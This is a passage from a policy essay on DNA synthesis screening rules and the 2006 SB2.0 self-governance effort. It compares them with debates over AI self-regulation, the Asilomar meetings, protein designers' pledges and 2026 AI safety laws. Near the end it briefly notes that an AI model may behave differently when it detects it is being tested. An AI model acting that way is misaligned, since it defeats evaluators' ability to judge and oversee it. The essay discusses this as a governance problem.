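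The replacement policy came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, sets out its terms. Anyone who receives federal life-science money must buy DNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers, which must check their customers, report flagged orders and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

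NIST will also test suppliers and their software, much as John Cumbers proposed in 2006. The IASB considered the idea in 2010. Until now the system has relied mostly on companies' own assurances.

Endy, now at Stanford, welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in Science. He was less sure that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy covers new benchtop machines but not those already in laboratories. She also regards screening as one measure among many and would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness.

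The larger gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) cites estimates that federally funded bodies make up roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA, though there are no official figures. Suppliers that want to sell to these bodies may find it simpler to screen everyone, but they are not required to. A later administration could also rewrite the policy.

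Only Congress can close that gap, and it has not yet done so. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197, and NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two and pass the result early in the next Congress. The Washington Examiner op-ed *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* says that a screening law would codify what responsible companies already do and give them an advantage over those that do not. Maurer made much the same argument for the boycott in 2006.

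Major American suppliers and many scientists have endorsed legislation for the whole market. Life-science researchers were among the signatories of GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which called in June for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Twenty years earlier, an open letter asking for mandatory rules came from the field's opponents.

Outside the United States most screening is still voluntary. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe the British guidance of October 2024 as comprehensive but without comparable means of enforcement. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen its orders, with fines of up to 5 per cent of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. A New Zealand bill that would mandate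 screening has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. China has no national screening policy, although some of its largest suppliers, including BGI, have joined the IGSC.

Nobody knows exactly how many companies screen. Mehta and Hopkins write that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly did and the smaller ones were inconsistent. Monrad and colleagues, whose organisation funds work on the problem, hope that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of suppliers will check both orders and customers. That target is a share of companies, so it is harder to reach than the 80 per cent of the market that the IGSC's founders held in 2009. It also suggests that many firms still do not screen properly. Screening has clearly spread since 2005, when five in twelve companies claimed to check every order, and most of this progress came without legal compulsion. But after twenty years, voluntary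 rules have not reached the remaining firms.

### The critics' route

The groups behind the 2006 letter kept pressing for binding rules, mainly on the release and sale of engineered organisms. In March 2012 Friends of the Earth, the International Center for Technology Assessment and the ETC Group published *The Principles for the Oversight of Synthetic Biology*, which 111 organisations endorsed. The *Principles* called for regulation written specifically for synthetic biology and for public participation at every stage. They also called for a moratorium on the release and commercial use of synthetic organisms until governments had such rules in place, but no government adopted one.

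They had more success with the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that nearly every country has joined, though the United States has not. In 2010 its members urged governments to take a precautionary approach to releasing synthetic life into the environment. In 2014 they asked governments to have effective systems for assessing and regulating such releases. In 2018 they called for case-by-case risk assessment of gene drives, which spread an engineered trait through a wild population, and, where appropriate, for the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected. By their 2024 meeting in Cali, Colombia, they were also planning to help poorer countries build expertise.

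These decisions are recommendations, and governments can ignore them. The binding rules in this area come mostly from the Cartagena Protocol, an agreement on trade in living modified organisms made under the convention, which was already in force when the synthetic biologists met in Berkeley. The convention gave the critics a version of the international discussion they had wanted, with expert groups and online forums where campaigners could argue with governments and industry. But this was a debate among specialists, not the local and national dialogue that the letter had described. The convention also didn't require anyone to screen DNA orders. The pressure for screening came from people worried about bioterrorism and, later, about AI, who said little about the questions of ownership and livelihood that mattered most to the critics.

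## How the episode is used in arguments over AI self-regulation

People who argue about whether AI developers can regulate themselves usually cite Asilomar and rarely mention SB2.0 by name. In a 2015 passage reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Nature's editors wrote that no scientific controversy was complete without calls for an "Asilomar-like" conference, and they counted artificial intelligence among the debates that had used it as a model. When people do mention synthetic biology, they tend to present it as another field that followed Asilomar's example. *The whack-a-mole governance challenge for AI-enabled synthetic biology* (Undheim, 2024) reviews 204 sources, and its table of key standards and guidelines includes the American guidance for DNA suppliers but not the SB2.0 declaration.

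The preference for Asilomar makes sense because it ended with rules that a government agency adopted, which gives both admirers and critics something definite to argue about. SB2.0 ended with a draft that apparently nobody signed. Supporters of a DNA screening law do draw on what happened after SB2.0. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that two decades of promoting voluntary measures have not produced enough screening. But its argument covers the whole period, not SB2.0 specifically, and is about DNA rather than AI.

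### Loke's six cases

The clearest exception is Jia Yuan Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, which he wrote as a summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that researches the worst possible outcomes of advanced AI. Loke wanted to know whether private groups had ever governed a risky technology in the way AI developers might, and what made such efforts more likely.

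He collected 20 leads from web searches, the literature and colleagues, and spent an hour or two on each. He then scored each high, moderate or low on three criteria: whether private actors led the effort, whether it dealt with harm to third parties, and whether it concerned a technology. Harm to third parties counted half as much as either of the others. Seven efforts looked similar enough to AI development, but he dropped the one that led to the American Air Commerce Act because he found too little about it.

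Six efforts remained. In 1939 and 1940, Leo Szilard and other physicists tried to keep nuclear research from reaching Germany, and molecular biologists later met at Asilomar. The other four were efforts by nanotechnology companies, DNA suppliers, the synthetic biologists, and biology journals seeking to restrict dangerous publications. Loke thought Szilard's campaign and Asilomar were the most successful. He judged the synthetic biologists' effort unsuccessful and linked this to the absence of gatekeepers.

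Gatekeepers are one of five factors he thinks favour self-governance. Szilard succeeded once the US National Academy of Sciences and the journals agreed to hold back sensitive papers. It also helps if the risk is prominent, as it was for physicists on the eve of war, and if governments seem likely to step in. A small field makes agreement easier, and so does the support of a few famous scientists. Support need not be unanimous, since James Watson and others opposed the recommendations at Asilomar.

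His explanation for the failure in Berkeley is half right. Synthetic biologists bought too little DNA to act as gatekeepers, but the organisers abandoned the vote before any supplier could respond to it. The lack of a gatekeeper also does not explain why the researchers dropped the hotline and the duty to report, since neither needed one.

Loke's verdict also depends partly on counting the synthetic biologists and the DNA suppliers separately. Both groups wanted suppliers to check the orders they received, and Keasling and Endy were involved with both. One could as easily treat the two groups' work as a single effort that stalled in 2006 and moved forward when the companies took it over. The verdict may also reflect the source Loke used most, a 2020 book by Stephen Maurer, who had led the work on the white paper and seen its proposals shelved.

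A bigger problem is that all six of Loke's cases are efforts that took place. To learn what makes self-governance more likely, he would also need cases in which researchers saw a danger and did nothing. He can compare only how well the efforts went, and four of the six come from biology.

Loke calls his ratings "highly subjective", says he is not a historian and doubts how far his findings generalise. He suspects that by looking for distinct efforts he missed industries where self-governance grew gradually. He also left out what are probably the two most important criteria for AI: whether the participants had conflicting interests, and whether the risks were too uncertain for them to agree on a solution. He had wanted to score both, but an hour's research on each case had not told him enough.

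He mainly recommended connecting familiar AI problems, such as privacy and biased algorithms, with long-term dangers, so that the risks would seem more real. Readers who commented on the study were not sure this followed. One pointed out that bombs and pathogens are violent and dramatic, so the cases might equally favour talking about the most extreme AI risks. Another worried that people would notice when a connection was forced and stop listening, or would neglect long-term problems that have no present-day counterpart. Somebody also suggested testing the ratings for statistical correlations, though six cases are hardly enough for that. The fairest comment was that the study contains hypotheses worth investigating but little evidence for them.

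### The quarrel over Asilomar

The better-known argument about AI concerns a different meeting, the invitation-only AI conference that the Future of Life Institute held at the Asilomar centre in January 2017. The institute is a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology. Participants wrote 23 voluntary principles on research, ethics and long-term issues, which thousands of people have since signed.

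Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that the institute copied the worst features of the 1975 meeting. Experts chose the questions and answered them, and everyone else could only read the result. Prominent critics of the industry, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, neither attended the conference nor signed the principles. Some of the principles are also narrow. One protects the data that people generate but not the data that companies collect about them.

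Blue and Hogan think the 2017 AI meeting was worse than the 1975 meeting in one respect, because many of the people behind it had money in AI, whereas publicly funded scientists ran the earlier one. Paul Berg had warned that once corporate scientists dominated a field "it will simply be too late" for the Asilomar approach. In 2000, veterans of the 1975 meeting met with ethicists, lawyers and officials to discuss its legacy. They agreed that the original model no longer suited new technologies, partly because of commercial conflicts of interest.

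They also object that the 2017 conference gave much of its attention to superintelligence and the distant future, at the expense of harms that AI was already causing, whereas the 1975 scientists discussed laboratory safety, which they understood. This part of the argument has aged least well, because highly capable AI is much less remote in 2026 than they allowed.

The charge that the institute entrenched industry control is also doubtful. Its March 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Blue and Hogan concede that the pause conflicted with the companies' pursuit of profit, so it is a poor example of the institute serving their interests. Their stronger argument is that the letter left the laboratories and outside experts to write the safety rules during the pause.

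They do not discuss SB2.0. They mention synthetic biology only as one of several fields to which people have applied the Asilomar model, and the article they cite for it dates from 2004, two years before the Berkeley conference. SB2.0 fits their account badly. They describe a model in which the public passively receives what experts decide, but in 2006 the drafts were on a public wiki, campaigners read the plan and objected, and the text changed. The episode better supports what they say about the agenda, because the resolutions never addressed the critics' questions about who should own the technology.

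Defenders of expert-led rules appeal to what experts know. Blue and Hogan report that Berg thought Asilomar worked because the scientists kept to plausible risks they could address. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, accepts several criticisms of the meeting, including that only one bioethicist attended and that biological warfare was off the agenda. But she rejects a choice between strict regulation from above and leaving scientists alone. She argues that a technology is easiest to steer early, when people know least about its effects, and that policymakers then need help from the people building it. She also counts training, professional norms and laboratory habits as forms of governance. Her AI examples include a leading conference that from 2020 required authors to describe the social consequences of their work.

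Sundaram's most relevant evidence comes from amateur biologists, the "hackers" whom the 2006 hotline was supposed to reach. Many community laboratories now interview prospective members, require them to work with others and make them accept a code of ethics. In 2020, some of these laboratories' leaders published a safety handbook with professional advice. Self-governance therefore developed among people many had assumed it could not reach, though someone working alone at home can still avoid all of it. Sundaram distinguishes between being an authority on a subject and being in authority over it, and she does not conclude that experts should have the last word.

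### The boycott returns

The closest AI counterpart to the 2006 proposals came from scientists who use AI to design proteins. They drew up a statement of shared values and voluntary commitments after a safety summit at the University of Washington in October 2023. According to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*, more than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries had signed it by its launch in March 2024. The statement, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), listed 186 signatories in April 2025, including the Nobel laureates David Baker and Frances Arnold.

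The third of their ten commitments is to buy synthetic DNA "only from providers that demonstrate adherence to industry-standard biosecurity screening practices". The 2006 declaration only encouraged people to avoid careless companies. The 2024 wording is firmer and closer to the boycott in the white paper, although it has no deadline. Two obstacles had disappeared by then. Suppliers had agreed on codes that gave "industry-standard" some meaning, and each scientist signed individually, so nobody had to speak for the field. UW Medicine notes that a signature did not imply the support of the signer's institution.

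The protein designers' commitments also include some of what the Berkeley drafters dropped. The designers promise to report concerning research practices and to review risks at regular, secure meetings. They also promise to help improve DNA screening. Their effort continued, whereas the 2006 working group seems to have lapsed. In January 2025 a follow-up meeting, described in *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, produced recommended actions for scientists, policymakers and funders.

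Signatories can still carry out the commitments however they like, and nobody checks whether they do. The promise to buy DNA from companies that screen orders is the easiest to test, because it only requires finding out which supplier a laboratory uses. The scientists also promise to look for "meaningful" risks in their own software and to limit the release of any system whose risks they cannot resolve, but each developer decides which risks are meaningful.

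The text suggests ways to strengthen the DNA promise. Journals could refuse papers from laboratories that used unscreened DNA, which would make them gatekeepers in Loke's sense. Scientists could also share a list of suppliers that screen, but this has a drawback that the 2006 debate overlooked. The Institute for Progress argues that screening can deter people even when some suppliers do not screen, as long as buyers cannot tell which ones. A published list would reveal this, as would John Cumbers's plan to publish test results. Any boycott would also require buyers to know which suppliers do not screen.

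The pledge spread slowly among companies. GeekWire reported that Google DeepMind's researchers, who had built the best-known program for predicting protein structures, were not among the early signers. A year later, the list included two people from the company. Both signed as individuals, so their signatures do not commit Google to anything.

### Endy at Asilomar

Drew Endy tried again in February 2025, when he and the historian Luis Campos brought about 300 people to Asilomar for a fiftieth-anniversary meeting called "The Spirit of Asilomar". Its five themes included AI and biotechnology. The organisers invited social scientists, artists, Indigenous people and critics as well as biologists.

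They also avoided the question of who could speak for everyone, which had troubled SB2.0. Participants wrote "entreaties", a term that let people sign without agreeing to every word, and the organisers published any that about 30 people endorsed. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Clark, 2025) describes this rule, and *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) reports that 27 entreaties passed. This worked better than the unsigned draft of 2006, but an entreaty needed the support of only a tenth of those present and was not binding.

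According to Cobb, who attended, the most detailed entreaty was about AI in biotechnology and outlined ways to prevent misuse. Rice University reported that one working group agreed that regulation should be adapted to each stage of development, from accessing data to making a molecule. Naomi Kosmehl of the campaign group Save Our Seeds writes in *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"* (2025) that only two of four planned groups on AI met and that a few participants opposed any regulation. She heard one scientist say "I don't want to be governed", though she had expected scientists to propose stronger rules for themselves.

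The opposition also resembled that of 2006. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) describes an open statement in which 49 organisations and 41 individuals rejected the meeting as a closed event for people who stood to gain. Some critical scientists had applied to attend but were not admitted, and the ETC Group had made a similar complaint in 2006. This time, other critics did attend, including Kosmehl. Jim Thomas, who had spoken for the ETC Group in 2006, had by then turned to AI too. His *Black Box Biotech* (2024) discusses the risks, hype and inequities of combining AI with synthetic biology.

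Cobb concluded from the episode that a technology should be debated before it becomes a business. He thinks AI is already past that point, so little can be done until the damage is overwhelming. He was too pessimistic about legislation, since a California law on AI safety took effect less than four months later. But he is right that AI is already a business, and this is what most separates it from the synthetic biology of 2006.

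### AI companies in late 2026

None of these writers compares SB2.0 with today's AI companies in any detail, though Loke does make the point about size. He thought the AI community as a whole was probably too large to govern itself, but that the groups trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) might be few enough to do so. The other comparisons here are inferences from the two records.

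The leading AI developers look more like the five DNA suppliers of 2009 than the researchers in Berkeley, because they are few and rich and each has someone who can sign an agreement on its behalf. But the suppliers gave up little when they agreed to screen orders. An AI company that delays a model may lose customers, investors and its lead to a rival that does not, so it has much stronger reasons to refuse or break an agreement. Loke did not have time to score this conflict of interest.

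AI also has no obvious counterpart to the drug companies that made DNA suppliers screen orders. Big customers of AI companies could insist on safety tests, and some may, to protect their own reputations. But they mostly want a capable model at a good price, and much of the harm from a dangerous one would fall on other people.

Compliance is also harder to check for AI. Suppliers can match a DNA order against known pathogens, but no comparable list exists for AI models. What a model can do depends on how people prompt it and what tools they give it, and it may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. The protein designers acknowledged part of the problem when they promised to improve the methods for evaluating their own software. DNA screening has limits too. The 2006 declaration conceded that screening programs could not identify novel hazards, and most of the hazards that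 worry people about AI are novel.

AI companies now face the legal danger that Ken Oye hinted at in 2006. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The proposed boycott would have been an agreement among customers to avoid certain sellers, while the alleged slowdown is an agreement among sellers to hold back their own product. Competition law is aimed more directly at the second kind of agreement, whatever the motive.

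The suit's claims are unproven, but they give companies a reason, or an excuse, to keep quiet about joint restraint. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the competition experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law requiring every company to take the same precautions would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to agree among themselves.

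Such laws have come faster for AI than for DNA. In 2023, leading developers began to publish voluntary safety frameworks, which set out how they test for and respond to dangerous abilities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish such frameworks and to report safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers, which the 2006 proposal for a duty to report did not. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

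This fits Loke's observation that governments tend to codify rules that private groups wrote first. The US government made screening a condition of research funding 18 years after SB2.0, while California's law made AI frameworks compulsory little more than two years after the first ones appeared. But companies that must publish a framework still decide much of its content, whereas the federal DNA policy specifies what suppliers should check and has NIST test their software. The penalties are also modest. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company the act covers.
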